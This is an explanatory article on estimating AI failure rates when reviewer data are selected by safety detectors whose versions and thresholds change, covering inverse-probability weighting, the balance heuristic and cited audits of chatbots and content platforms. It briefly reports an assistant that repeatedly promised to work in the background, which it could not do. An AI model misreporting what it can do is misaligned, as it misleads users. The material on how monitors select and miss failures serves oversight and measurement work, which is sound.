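# Pooling AI failure data collected under changing detectors and flag thresholds

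## How failure datasets build up while the detector changes

A failure dataset contains outputs from an AI system and reviewers' judgements of whether each one was a failure, such as a harmful answer or an invented fact. Developers and online platforms use these datasets to estimate how often a system fails and to train the software that monitors it. Failures are rare in ordinary use, so reviewers who read outputs at random would find very few. Many teams therefore use a detector to choose much of what reviewers read. A detector is a classifier, or a language model acting as a judge, that scores outputs and flags some for review.

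Collecting failure data takes months, and the detector changes during that time. Engineers retrain it, which produces a new version, or they move the threshold, the score at or above which it flags an output. The items that people review between two consecutive changes form a batch. Eventually someone combines the batches into a single table and computes a failure rate from it, even though the rows were selected by different procedures. Survey statisticians worked out in the 1940s and 1950s how to handle samples in which some items were more likely to be selected than others. Their methods also work for failure data if certain conditions hold, but a changing detector makes those conditions harder to meet.

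### From an output to a stored label

In the simplest pipeline, the AI system produces an output, the detector scores it, and the threshold determines whether it is flagged. A person then reads the flagged output and stores a label. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) treats flagging as the choice of one number, λ, that maps a stream of safety signals to a verdict of safe or unsafe. The signal can be a probability from a separate verifier model, or one that takes less compute and comes from inside the model that wrote the output.

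Real pipelines often have further stages, and each removes some of the data. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations in which Anthropic's Claude might disempower its users, ran a cheap screening model before a stronger, more expensive classifier. The screen was meant to reduce the volume, and on a test set of 5,000 conversations it discarded 78.4%. It also discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe warning signs, and improving the stronger classifier would not recover them because they never reach it.

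Random sampling avoids these problems but requires very large samples. A failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 draws. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) estimated failure rates for OpenAI's models from unflagged samples. They used roughly 100,000 public conversations, for which each model wrote a new final answer, and at least on the order of 200,000 production conversations per model. A language model did the grading in that study. Human reviewers could not read that many conversations, so the detector is still needed to select what they review.

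### One audit with two thresholds

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, report data from a pipeline whose flag threshold changed partway through. They audited Ash, a mental-health chatbot from the company Slingshot AI, using 10,000 random conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. A language-model judge checked each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In September, one positive run out of four triggered a flag, and clinicians then read the flagged conversations that Ash's own safety classifier had missed. The clinicians could not keep up with the false alarms, so in December the team required three positive runs out of four. The judge model, its prompt and the number of runs stayed the same.

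Flags fell 61%, from 576 in September to 224 in December, mostly because the threshold rose. Of the September flags, 318 rested on only one or two positive runs and would not have met the December threshold. Applying that threshold to both months gives a fall from 258 to 224, or 13%. Someone who did not know about the threshold change would take the full 61% for a drop in risky conversations.

The failure rate has the same problem. Clinicians found three conversations, all from September, in which a user brought up self-harm and got no crisis resources. Stamatis and colleagues divide these three by the 800 flags from both months and report 0.38%. They describe that rate as reflecting the December threshold, but 318 of the 800 flags fell below it. All three failures had at least three positive runs, so applying the December threshold to both months gives 3 out of 482, or 0.62%. Both rates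 apply only to flagged conversations. Among the 20,000 Ash conversations, the rate is 0.015%, provided the judge and the clinicians missed no failures.

To check that proviso, the team also drew an audit sample, a set of outputs selected for review at a known random rate regardless of the detector's result. Clinicians read 600 random conversations without knowing how the judge had labeled them. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. With no failures in 600, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.5%. That bound doesn't depend on the judge being accurate, but it is about thirty times the 0.015% figure.

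### Moved thresholds and retrained detectors

A team may move a threshold because of reviewer capacity or because of the consequences of mistakes, which depend on how rare the failures are. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If the test wrongly flags 1% of healthy people, it flags about a hundred of them for every sick person. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses some true cases, and a team may choose a different balance between the two at different times.

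Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) shows how much such a decision can change the counts. The company had estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. It raised the thresholds of its automated systems, switched some systems off and gave others additional signals. The amount of content it acted on then fell across a range of policy areas, partly because of these changes, while its estimates of how common violating content was stayed about level for most types of violation. A dataset built from the removals would have shrunk and changed in composition, even though the content on the platform had changed little.

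Developers retrain detectors partly because language and social norms shift. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey of how platforms catch abusive content, notes that a safety system can become outdated without anyone noticing. Developers may also start with a deliberately crude detector and refine it later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company launched its model Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that sent almost all biology queries to a less capable model. Some weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define the classifier's scope, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology queries to the weaker model. Teams that use another company's detector may not learn that it has been retrained, as happened to users of Google's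 Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity.

Which of the two changes took place matters to anyone who later pools the data. The detector flags an output $x$ when its score $s(x)$ is at least the threshold $t$. If the team raises $t$ without changing $s$, every output flagged under the new threshold would also have been flagged under the old one. The batch collected under the lower threshold also has labels for outputs that scored between the two thresholds. Stamatis and colleagues used the 318 September conversations with one or two positive runs to check what the December threshold was likely to miss, and found no failures among them.

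Retraining replaces $s$ with a new function $s'$. Generally, the old version then flags some outputs that the new one doesn't, and the new version flags some that the old one didn't, even when both flag the same number. Anthropic illustrates its update as a boundary sliding along a line from harmful to benign content, as if only the threshold had moved, but its text describes a classifier that has become better at telling benign queries from dual-use ones. A detector can improve in that way only by ranking some outputs differently, and once the ranking changes, one flagged set is no longer guaranteed to contain the other.

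Language-model judges may flag a conversation on one run and pass it on the next. In the Ash audit, 231 of the September conversations drew a flag in only one run of four. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, saw 2.4% of one model's flags change when they labelled the same comments again in a later batch. With such a detector, each conversation has a probability of being flagged. Suppose that each run flags a certain conversation with probability $q$, independently of the other runs. The September rule, which requires at least one flag in four runs, flags it with probability $1-(1-q)^4$. The December rule, which requires at least three, flags it with probability $4q^3(1-q)+q^4$. At $q = 0.25$ these come to 68% and 5%, so a borderline conversation could still be flagged in December, but with less than a tenth of its September probability. Within one set of four runs, every conversation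 flagged under the stricter rule is also flagged under the looser one, but a fresh set of runs under the stricter rule can flag a conversation that an earlier set under the looser rule passed.

### Selection rules, inclusion probabilities and weights

The selection rule decides whether a person reads an output. It consists of the detector version, threshold, sampling rates, daily caps and filters, and a change to any part of it starts a new batch. In the Ash audit, a conversation qualified for September's clinician review only if the user had agreed to share data for research, it had at least three messages, it fell into the random sample of 10,000, the judge flagged it at least once in four runs, and the safety classifier had missed it.

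The inclusion probability of an output is its chance of review under a given selection rule. Take a pipeline that reviews half of all flagged outputs and 1% of the rest. If the detector flags an output with probability $f$, the inclusion probability of that output is

$$\pi = 0.5f + 0.01(1-f).$$

For a detector that always gives the same answer, $f$ is 1 or 0, and $\pi$ is 0.5 or 0.01.

An inverse-probability weight is $1/\pi$, where $\pi$ is the probability that an output enters the reviewed sample. A reviewed output with $\pi = 0.5$ counts as two outputs, itself and one like it that nobody read, and a reviewed output with $\pi = 0.01$ counts as a hundred. Each output has probability $\pi$ of being counted $1/\pi$ times, so on average it counts $\pi \times 1/\pi = 1$, the same as every other output. This requires the true $\pi$, which must be above zero because the weight is undefined for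 an output that could never have reached a reviewer.

The weighted sample then describes the target population, the body of outputs that the estimate is about, which somebody has to choose. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), who run such a system at Pinterest, want the share of a given day's views that went to policy-violating content, as they describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. Each post counts once per view in that population, so a post that nobody saw does not count. The share of posts that violate the policy would be a different number even with the same labels, because its target population is posts rather than views.

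Their system is also evidence that a detector can guide sampling without biasing the estimate. Each item's chance of selection is proportional to its views times a risk score, plus a small floor so that every item can be selected, and the estimator divides by that chance. For the same number of labels, the sample contains 6 to 11 times as many violations as one drawn by views alone. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk score progressively worse in a simulation, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, in relative terms, while its confidence interval widened by 27% and then 63%. In production, they run the old and new scores side by side whenever they replace the scoring model, and so far they have seen modest changes in the width of the interval and no jump in the estimate. The method requires knowing the selection probabilities, which Pinterest does because it set them.

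### The two-batch example

The following example shows the error caused by ignoring the probabilities. An AI system produces 1,000,000 outputs in each of two periods, and 1,000 outputs in each period are failures, a true rate of 0.1%. Version 1 of the detector runs in the first period and version 2 in the second. Each version would flag 10,000 outputs in either period, but not all the same ones, so the outputs fall into four cells: flagged by both versions, by version 1 only, by version 2 only, or by neither. Reviewers read a random half of the outputs flagged by the version in use and a random 1% of the others. For simplicity, reviewers never make mistakes, each version always gives the same answer on the same output, and the two periods have the same mix of outputs.

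| Cell | Flagged by | Outputs per period | Failures per period | Review rate, period 1 | Review rate, period 2 | Reviews, both periods | Failures found, both periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | versions 1 and 2 | 4,000 | 600 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4,000 | 600 |
| B | version 1 only | 6,000 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 3,060 | 51 |
| C | version 2 only | 6,000 | 200 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 3,060 | 102 |
| D | neither | 984,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 19,680 | 2 |
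| Total | | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | | | 29,800 | 755 |

The last two columns show expected values. Simple pooling divides total failures by total reviews, which gives 755 out of 29,800, or 2.5%. The true rate is 0.1%, so the pooled figure is about 25 times too high.

More data will not correct the pooled figure, because ten times the traffic at the same review rates would still give 2.5%, with a narrower interval. The figure depends heavily on how the team split its reviewing time, so it is not the AI system's failure rate. If the reviewers had read only flagged outputs, they would have found 750 failures in 10,000 reviews and reported 7.5%. The detector still helped them find failures, since 29,800 reviews of randomly drawn outputs would have turned up about 30.

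Comparing the batches is also misleading, in a less dramatic but perhaps more dangerous way. The AI system did not change between them, but version 2 of the detector is better at finding failures. As a result, recorded failures rose 14%, from 353 in 14,900 reviews (2.4%) to 402 in 14,900 (2.7%).

Within each cell, however, the pool gives the correct failure rate. Cell A has 600 failures in 4,000 reviews, or 15%, and in each period 600 of the 4,000 outputs in cell A are failures. The same holds for B, C and D, because all the outputs in a cell had the same chance of review in any one period. The error comes entirely from combining the cells in the wrong proportions, since cell D makes up 98.4% of the traffic but only 66% of the pool.

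### Which questions the wrong proportions spoil

Any estimate that averages over cells needs a correction. The overall failure rate is the most obvious example, and the mix of failure types is another. Suppose each cell contains a different kind of failure. The kind in cell D accounts for 10% of failures in the traffic but only 2 out of 755, or 0.3%, in the pool. A team that set its priorities by the pool would barely notice this kind of failure.

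The collected data overstates detector recall, the share of all failures that a detector flags, because the detector's own flags determined which failures were mostly collected. Version 1 flags 70% of all failures. In the pool, 651 of the 755 failures lie in cells A and B, so its recall appears to be 86%. In the first batch alone, version 1 flagged 350 of the 353 failures, so its recall appears to be 99%.

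Precision, the share of flagged outputs that are failures, is less predictable. The first batch alone gives the correct precision for version 1, with 350 failures in 5,000 reviewed flags, or 7%. Pooling the two batches makes the estimate too high, at 651 failures in 7,060 reviews of outputs that version 1 would flag, or 9.2%, because reviewers read cell A at the high rate in both periods but cell B at that rate in only one.

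Training a classifier minimises its average loss, a measure of its errors, and an unweighted average over the pool counts each cell by its share of the pool instead of its share of the traffic. A model flexible enough to tell the four cells apart could still learn the right failure probability for each, since the pool has the right failure rate within each cell, but a model that cannot tell them apart will learn something near 2.5% for all of them. Most real models can only partly tell them apart, and they fit the kinds of output that the detectors sent for review at the expense of the rest. Weighting the losses corrects the proportions, but a single reviewed failure from cell D then counts as much in training as fifty from cell A.

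Collecting examples of failures requires no correction for how they were found, because one real case is enough to show that a failure exists. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), AI judges searched ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, a filter that roughly doubled the chance of finding a violation of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. They found, among other failures, an assistant that kept promising to work in the background, which it could not do. The absence of a kind of failure from the collection does not show that it never happens, because it may leave users in a good mood.

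Test sets made from hard cases are also fine, as long as nobody treats their error rates as the rates in actual use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives this caveat about its own benchmarks. Comparing two models on such a set takes more care. On the addendum's new mental-health test, the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model gave acceptable answers 27% of the time and the October version 93%. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models had handled badly, so part of the gap comes from how it chose the cases.

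## Weighting each item by the rule of its own batch

In the two-batch example, simple pooling got the failure rate right within each cell but mixed the cells in the wrong proportions. The most direct fix is to give each reviewed item an own-rule weight, which is one divided by its inclusion probability under its batch's selection rule. A cell-C failure then counts as 100 failures if reviewers found it in period 1, and as 2 if they found it in period 2.

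### The estimator and why it is unbiased

Let $U_k$ be the outputs produced while rule $k$ was in force, and let $S_k$ be the ones that reviewers read. Write $y_i = 1$ if output $i$ is a failure and $y_i = 0$ if it isn't, and $\pi_k(i)$ for its inclusion probability under rule $k$. The estimated number of failures in period $k$ is

$$\hat T_k = \sum_{i \in S_k} \frac{y_i}{\pi_k(i)},$$

and the estimate for the whole dataset is the sum of the $\hat T_k$. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson, who published it in 1952.

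The proof that it is unbiased takes one line. Output $i$ adds $y_i/\pi_k(i)$ to the sum with probability $\pi_k(i)$, and otherwise adds nothing, so

$$E[\hat T_k] = \sum_{i \in U_k} \pi_k(i)\,\frac{y_i}{\pi_k(i)} = \sum_{i \in U_k} y_i = T_k,$$

where $T_k$ is the true number of failures in the period. Nothing here depends on the detector being accurate, or on outputs being selected independently of one another. The proof does need the correct $\pi_k(i)$, and it needs $\pi_k(i) > 0$ for every failure. If reviewers in the two-batch example had read only flagged outputs, own-rule weights would have given 1,500 failures instead of 2,000.

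An older version, the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator of 1943, suits samples in which the same item can be drawn more than once. Each of $m$ draws picks item $i$ with probability $p_i$, and the estimate is the average of $y_i/p_i$ over the draws. The same cancellation makes it unbiased.

To get a failure rate, a team divides the estimated number of failures by the number of outputs in its logs. If the logs do not record the number of outputs, the team can divide by the sum of the weights of all reviewed items instead. This ratio has a small bias, of order $1/n$ for $n$ sampled items. *The square root rule for adaptive importance sampling* (Owen and Zhou, 2019) notes the same bias for the equivalent estimator in simulation work. The ratio also requires every output, not just every failure, to have had some chance of review, but it works even when the team knows the inclusion probabilities only up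 to a constant factor.

Machine-learning researchers call the own-rule estimator naive inverse propensity scoring. They use it to estimate, for example, how a new version of a website's ad-selection system would have done. The data are logs from several older versions, each of which picked ads at random with known probabilities. Agarwal, Basu and colleagues (2017), in *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers*, call the older versions logging policies. They multiply each logged response by the new version's probability of picking that ad and divide by the probability under the policy that actually picked it. For failure data, 1 replaces the new version's probability, because every output in the target population counts once.

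In that literature, every log is used to estimate the same quantity, so the naive estimator averages the estimates in proportion to log size. Kallus, Saito and Uehara (2020) explain in *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies* that this requires each dataset on its own to cover every action the new policy might take. If one dataset doesn't cover an action, the average is biased even if another dataset does.

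### The two-batch example with own-rule weights

The table shows the average number of failures found in each cell, multiplied by their weight.

| Cell | Period 1 | Period 2 | Estimated failures | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 × 2 | 300 × 2 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| B | 50 × 2 | 1 × 100 | 200 | 10,200 |
| C | 2 × 100 | 100 × 2 | 400 | 20,400 |
| D | 1 × 100 | 1 × 100 | 200 | 20,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 53,000 |

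The total is right on average, and dividing it by 2,000,000 outputs gives the true rate of 0.1%. The variances in the table assume that the number of failures found is a Poisson count, whose variance equals its mean, so each entry contributes the number found times the weight squared. (Holding the true number of failures fixed would lower the total variance by about 4%.) The standard deviation is $\sqrt{53{,}000}$, or about 230, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 1,550 to 2,450.

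Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from about five of the 755 failures that reviewers find on average. These five each carry weight 100 and together contribute 50,000 of the total variance of 53,000. The worst case is cell C in period 1, where reviewers find two failures on average. They have a 14% chance of finding none, which lowers the estimated total by 200, and a 5% chance of finding five or more, which raises it by at least 300. Reviewers find about a hundred cell-C failures in period 2, but own-rule weights don't use these when estimating period 1. Pooled weights have lower variance because they do use them.

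Even so, using the detector to choose outputs for review gives a more precise estimate than drawing them at random. The same 29,800 reviews of randomly drawn outputs would give a standard deviation of about 366, and getting down to 230 would take some 75,000. If the team can review more outputs, it should add ones that the detector did not flag. Raising their review rate from 1% to 2% would take 19,800 more reviews and lower the standard deviation to about 167.

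### Drift and retraining

Own-rule weights depend only on how an item was chosen for review, and each period gets its own total, so the method still works when failure rates or traffic change between batches. Suppose twice as many outputs in every cell are failures in period 2. The review rates stay the same, so the weights do too, and the estimates average 1,000 for the first period and 2,000 for the second. Their sum, 3,000, is correct. A shift of traffic from cell B to cell C would not bias the sum either. But the weights cannot correct for a change in what reviewers call a failure, because the sum would then combine counts of two different things.

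Separate totals also allow a fair comparison of the periods. With own-rule weights, the spurious 14% rise in recorded failures disappears because both estimates average 1,000. But the comparison isn't very sensitive. The difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of about 230, so failures would have to rise by about 45% to stand out from the noise.

Retraining raises a subtler worry. Engineers may have trained version 2 on the labels from period 1, in which case the second selection rule depends on what reviewers happened to find under the first. Owen and Zhou deal with the same situation in simulations that adjust their sampling as they go. Take the period-1 data as given, whatever they turned out to be. Version 2 is then a fixed detector, its inclusion probabilities are known, and the proof above applies to period 2 unchanged. Period 2's error therefore averages zero whatever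 the error in period 1 was:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat T_1, \hat T_2) = E\big[(\hat T_1 - T_1)\,E(\hat T_2 - T_2 \mid \text{batch 1})\big] = 0.$$

The two estimates are not independent, but they are uncorrelated, which is enough for their variances to add.

*Active Measurement* (Hamilton, Lai and colleagues, 2025) allows the selection rule to change after every label, so a batch can be a single item. One task was to count the swallows in a photograph of a large flock. An image model predicts how many birds each tile of the photograph contains, and the program draws a tile with probability proportional to the prediction. A person counts the birds in that tile, and the model can learn from the count before the next draw. Each round's estimate is the total count from the tiles already labelled, plus the new tile's count divided by its probability of being drawn in that round. After 50 tiles, the combined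 estimate was 11,977 birds, give or take 1,076, and the true count was 12,486.

### Why more data can hurt

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise, and adding a batch can make it less precise. Agarwal and colleagues show this with a toy example that has two inputs. For each input, one action has a reward of 10 and the other a reward of 1. The new policy picks the better action 80% of the time, so its true average reward is 8.2. One old policy picked the better action 90% of the time and another only 20%, and there is one logged response from each.

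Under the 90% policy, a payoff of 10 enters the estimate as $10 \times 0.8/0.9 \approx 8.9$, close to the true value of 8.2. Under the 20% policy, a payoff of 10 enters as $10 \times 0.8/0.2 = 40$, and a payoff of 1 enters as 0.25. Their expected value is also 8.2, but neither is close to it. The variance of one weighted response is 4.27 under the 90% policy and 252.81 under the 20% policy. Averaging the two responses gives a variance of $(4.27 + 252.81)/4 = 64.27$. Discarding the response from the 20% policy cuts the variance to 4.27.

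If the worse batch has $r$ times as many items as the better one, the plain average does worse than the better batch alone once the worse batch's variance per item is more than $2 + r$ times as large. A small bad batch therefore does damage at a lower variance per item than a large one, because a large batch has more items to average over. Agarwal and colleagues found this pattern on three real classification datasets, where dropping a logging policy's data helped most when the policy was very unlike the new one and had contributed relatively few responses.

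In the two-batch example, the variances are 31,400 for period 1 and 21,600 for period 2, a ratio of about 1.5. With equal-sized batches, dropping the noisier one helps only when the ratio exceeds 3, so both are worth keeping. Ignoring period 1 and doubling the period-2 estimate would raise the standard deviation from 230 to 294. If reviewers had read only 0.3% of unflagged outputs in period 1, using both batches would give a standard deviation of about 351. Dropping period 1 would then be an improvement, provided that failures were as common in period 1 as in period 2. Without that assumption, the period-2 data cannot replace the period-1 data.

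### Weighting batches by their precision

Deleting a batch gives it a weight of zero, but a weight between zero and full is usually better. If several unbiased, uncorrelated estimates have the same target, the weighted average with the smallest variance gives each a weight proportional to one over its variance. In the toy example, these weights are about 2% and 98%, and the variance falls to 4.19, slightly lower than with deletion.

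In the two-batch example, inverse-variance weighting gives period 1 a weight of 41% and period 2 a weight of 59%, and it lowers the standard deviation only slightly, from 230 to 226. Unlike the plain sum, it assumes that the failure rate is the same in both periods. If the true counts were 1,000 and 1,500, the plain sum would average the correct total of 2,500, but the weighted estimate would average about 2,590.

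The variances also have to be estimated from the data, which tends to make the pooled estimate too low when failures are rare. Owen and Zhou explain that when a few large weights dominate, a batch that happens to find few of the heavily weighted failures gets both a low estimate and a low estimated variance. Inverse-variance weighting then gives a batch the most influence when its estimate is too low. A batch with no failures has an estimated variance of zero, so its inverse-variance weight is undefined.

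In the two-batch example, reviewers have a 5% chance of finding none of the weight-100 failures in period 1. The estimate for that batch is then about 700 failures with an estimated standard deviation of 37, when the true count is 1,000 and the true standard deviation is 177. If period 2 goes as expected, inverse-variance weighting puts 94% of the weight on period 1 and gives a total of about 1,440, while the plain sum gives 1,700. Averaged over all possible review outcomes, estimated inverse-variance weights give about 1,910 failures instead of 2,000, so the team accepts a bias of about 90 to try to reduce the standard deviation by 4. Underestimated variance also affects confidence intervals, even without inverse-variance weighting. *DISCount* (2023), which uses detectors to guide counting in image collections, warns that skewed weights make the variance easy to underestimate.

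More favourable results come from studies of outcomes that are not rare. Agarwal and colleagues found that estimated weights performed almost as well as the ideal ones after a few hundred samples, with a payoff equal to the number of correct labels in a response. *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation* (Huh and Seo, 2026) compared estimators on four classification datasets, with a payoff of 1 for each correct answer. With equal amounts of data from a well-matched and a badly matched logging policy, naive weighting had a standard deviation 2.3 to 4.3 times that of the inverse-variance average. When Huh and Seo also had to estimate the logging probabilities, the inverse-variance average sometimes lost its advantage over pooled weights because the variance estimates were noisy.

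Some methods remove the bias. Kallus and colleagues split the data, estimate the weights on one part and apply them to the other, so that chance variation in a batch no longer affects its own weight. With only five heavily weighted failures to split, though, the weights would be very noisy. Hamilton and colleagues estimate an early round's variance partly from labels collected in later rounds, and find that this makes inverse-variance weighting practical in some settings. Owen and Zhou prefer to fix the weights in advance, in proportion to the square root of the round number. If the variance of the rounds falls as $k^{-y}$ for any $y$ between 0 and 1, their rule gives at most 12.5% more variance than the best possible weights. For two batches it gives weights of 41% and 59%, which happen to be the ideal weights in the example. The rule still assumes that every batch has the same failure rate.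 For failure data collected over months, the plain sum looks like the better default, unless one batch is far noisier than the rest.

### Own-rule weighting at Pinterest

The Pinterest system that Dobi and colleagues describe draws a new sample every day and weights it by that day's own probabilities. For a post $j$ with $C_j$ views and risk score $s_j$, the sampling weight and the probability of selection on each draw are

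$$w_j = C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma} + \epsilon), \qquad p_j = \frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the small floor under every post's chance of selection, and posts with no score yet get a filled-in value such as the day's median. In production both exponents are 1. With $Y_i = 1$ for a violation, the estimated share of views that went to violations is a ratio of two Hansen–Hurwitz estimates, summed over the draws:

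$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i C_i Y_i / p_i}{\sum_i C_i / p_i}.$$

The exponent $\gamma$ controls how strongly the sampling favors posts with high risk scores, and setting it too high makes the estimates less precise. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 posts, of which 0.5% were violations, and drew samples of 10,000. Raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, and raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by a further 15% or so. At $\gamma = 4$, a fifth of the sample were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at $\gamma = 1$. A few posts with low scores and very large weights dominated every estimate, much as the weight-100 failures do in the two-batch example.

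In the simulation of a worsening score, the intervals widened because the share of violations in the sample fell from 1.9% to 1.2% and then 0.8%. The effective sample size, a standard measure of how much uneven weights reduce precision, hardly changed. A team watching only that measure would have missed the wider intervals, so Pinterest's dashboards also track the number of violations found.

Whenever Pinterest changes its scoring model, it compares estimates made with the old and new scores, which is a good test of own-rule weighting. Both estimates describe the same traffic, so drift cannot explain a gap between them, and a gap beyond chance would suggest an error in the recorded probabilities or the code. The system stores the sampled posts with their weights and the versions of the policy, prompt and labelling model. For alerts, it averages seven daily estimates with equal weights, which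 avoids the problems with estimated variances. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, it can typically detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5%.

Large weights also magnify labelling mistakes. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views go to violations and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless content, about half of the measured violations are false. In the two-batch example, a reviewer who misjudged one harmless output in 10,000 would add about 200 to the total of 2,000, nearly all of it from two false alarms with weight 100. If the labeller catches a share $r$ of true violations and wrongly marks a share $f$ of harmless content, the corrected estimate is $(\hat\theta - f)/(r - f)$. Pinterest estimates $r$ and $f$ from a subsample drawn with the same probabilities as the main sample, because the labeller may make more mistakes on some kinds of post than on others. It applies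 the correction once $f$ reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

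## Weighting by all the rules at once: the balance heuristic

Weighting each output by its own batch's rule can give identical outputs from different batches very different weights, and the few large weights cause most of the noise. Pooled weights are based on how likely all the rules together were to send such an output to a reviewer, so identical outputs get the same weight in every batch.

### From weighting functions to the balance heuristic

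The method comes from computer graphics. Eric Veach and Leonidas Guibas published it in 1995, and Veach's 1997 thesis chapter *Multiple Importance Sampling* sets out the proofs. Its main example is the highlight that a lamp leaves on a shiny surface. A program can estimate the highlight's brightness by following random directions in which the surface reflects strongly, or by picking random points on the lamp. The first way works better for a large lamp and a polished surface, and the second for a small lamp and a dull surface. Most scenes contain some of each, so the program draws samples both ways and has to combine them.

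Suppose the aim is to estimate the integral of a function $f(x)$, and sampling method $k$ draws $n_k$ samples $X_{kj}$ with density $p_k(x)$. Veach's general estimator gives each method a weighting function $w_k(x)$:

$$\hat F = \sum_k \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{j=1}^{n_k} w_k(X_{kj})\,\frac{f(X_{kj})}{p_k(X_{kj})}.$$

The weighting functions must add up to one wherever $f(x)$ is not zero, and $w_k(x)$ must be zero wherever method $k$ cannot produce $x$. Under those two conditions the estimator is unbiased, because the density cancels when one averages over the draws:

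$$E[\hat F] = \sum_k \int w_k(x) f(x)\,dx = \int f(x)\,dx.$$

Nearly every unbiased way of combining the samples fits this form. Setting each $w_k$ to the constant $n_k/\sum_l n_l$ gives the plain average that own-rule weights produce. Setting each $w_k$ to 1 in its own region and 0 elsewhere means that only one method's samples count in each region.

To choose among the possibilities, Veach writes the variance as

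$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat F) = \int \sum_k \frac{w_k(x)^2 f(x)^2}{n_k p_k(x)}\,dx \;-\; \sum_k \frac{\mu_k^2}{n_k}, \qquad \mu_k = \int w_k(x) f(x)\,dx.$$

One can minimise the integral separately at each $x$. There $f(x)^2$ is just a number, so the task is to make $\sum_k w_k^2/(n_k p_k)$ as small as possible while the $w_k$ add up to one. At the minimum, $w_k/(n_k p_k)$ has the same value for every $k$, which gives

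$$w_k(x) = \frac{n_k p_k(x)}{\sum_l n_l p_l(x)}.$$

This weighting is called the balance heuristic. With it, each sample $x$ contributes $f(x)/\sum_l n_l p_l(x)$ to the estimate. The name comes from the fact that this contribution is the same whichever method drew the sample.

### The pooled weight for a screened stream

A team that screens AI outputs does not draw them from a density of its own choosing, so the formula needs translating. Let $p(x)$ be the density of outputs in the traffic. Rule $k$ screens $N_k$ outputs and sends output $x$ to a reviewer with probability $\pi_k(x)$. The reviewed outputs then have density $p_k(x) = p(x)\pi_k(x)/Z_k$, where the normalising constant $Z_k$ is the overall review rate under the rule. The expected number of reviews is $n_k = N_k Z_k$. Multiplying the two gives

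$$n_k p_k(x) = N_k\,p(x)\,\pi_k(x),$$

and $Z_k$ has gone. The failure rate is the integral of $y(x)p(x)$, where $y(x)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so each reviewed item contributes

$$\frac{y(x)\,p(x)}{\sum_k N_k\,p(x)\,\pi_k(x)} = \frac{y(x)}{\sum_k N_k \pi_k(x)}.$$

The density $p(x)$ cancels as well, so the team needs only the volumes $N_k$ and the inclusion probabilities. This matters in practice because nobody could say how probable a particular paragraph of text is.

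Veach fixes the number of samples in advance, whereas the number of reviews in a screened stream is random. The estimate is still unbiased because, on average, the rules together send $p(x)\sum_k N_k\pi_k(x)$ outputs of kind $x$ to reviewers, and dividing by $\sum_k N_k\pi_k(x)$ gives $p(x)$.

To estimate the number of failures in the whole dataset, the team multiplies each weight by the total volume $N = \sum_k N_k$. This gives $N/\sum_k N_k\pi_k(x)$, which is one over the average inclusion probability, with each rule counting in proportion to its traffic. In the two-batch example, where the volumes are equal, a failure in cell B or cell C counts as 3.92 failures. If period 2 had three times as much traffic as period 1, a cell-B failure would count as 7.5 and a cell-C failure as 2.6. The weights in cells A and D would stay at 2 and 100, because both rules give those cells the same inclusion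 probability. If the team knows only the ratio of the volumes, it can still get a failure rate by dividing by the summed weights, as with own-rule weights.

The pooled weight doesn't depend on which batch an item came from. A team that merged its batches into one table and lost the batch column can still compute every pooled weight if it knows what the rules were and how much traffic each one screened. Without the column, though, it can't compute own-rule weights, compare the periods, or check whether the failure rate changed between them.

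### The two-batch example with pooled weights

The table compares the variance of the pooled estimate with that of the own-rule estimate. In both cases, we treat the number of failures found as a Poisson count.

| Cell | Sum of the two review rates | Failures found | Pooled weight | Estimated failures | Variance, own-rule weights | Variance, pooled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 600 | 2 | 1,200 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
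| B | 0.51 | 51 | 3.92 | 200 | 10,200 | 784 |
| C | 0.51 | 102 | 3.92 | 400 | 20,400 | 1,569 |
| D | 0.02 | 2 | 100 | 200 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | | 755 | | 2,000 | 53,000 | 24,753 |

The standard deviation falls from 230 to 157, and the 95% interval narrows to roughly 1,690 to 2,310. With own-rule weights, the team would need about twice as many reviews to get the same precision. All of the gain comes from cells B and C. In those cells, reviewers find on average three failures in the period whose detector missed them, and each now counts as 3.92 failures instead of 100.

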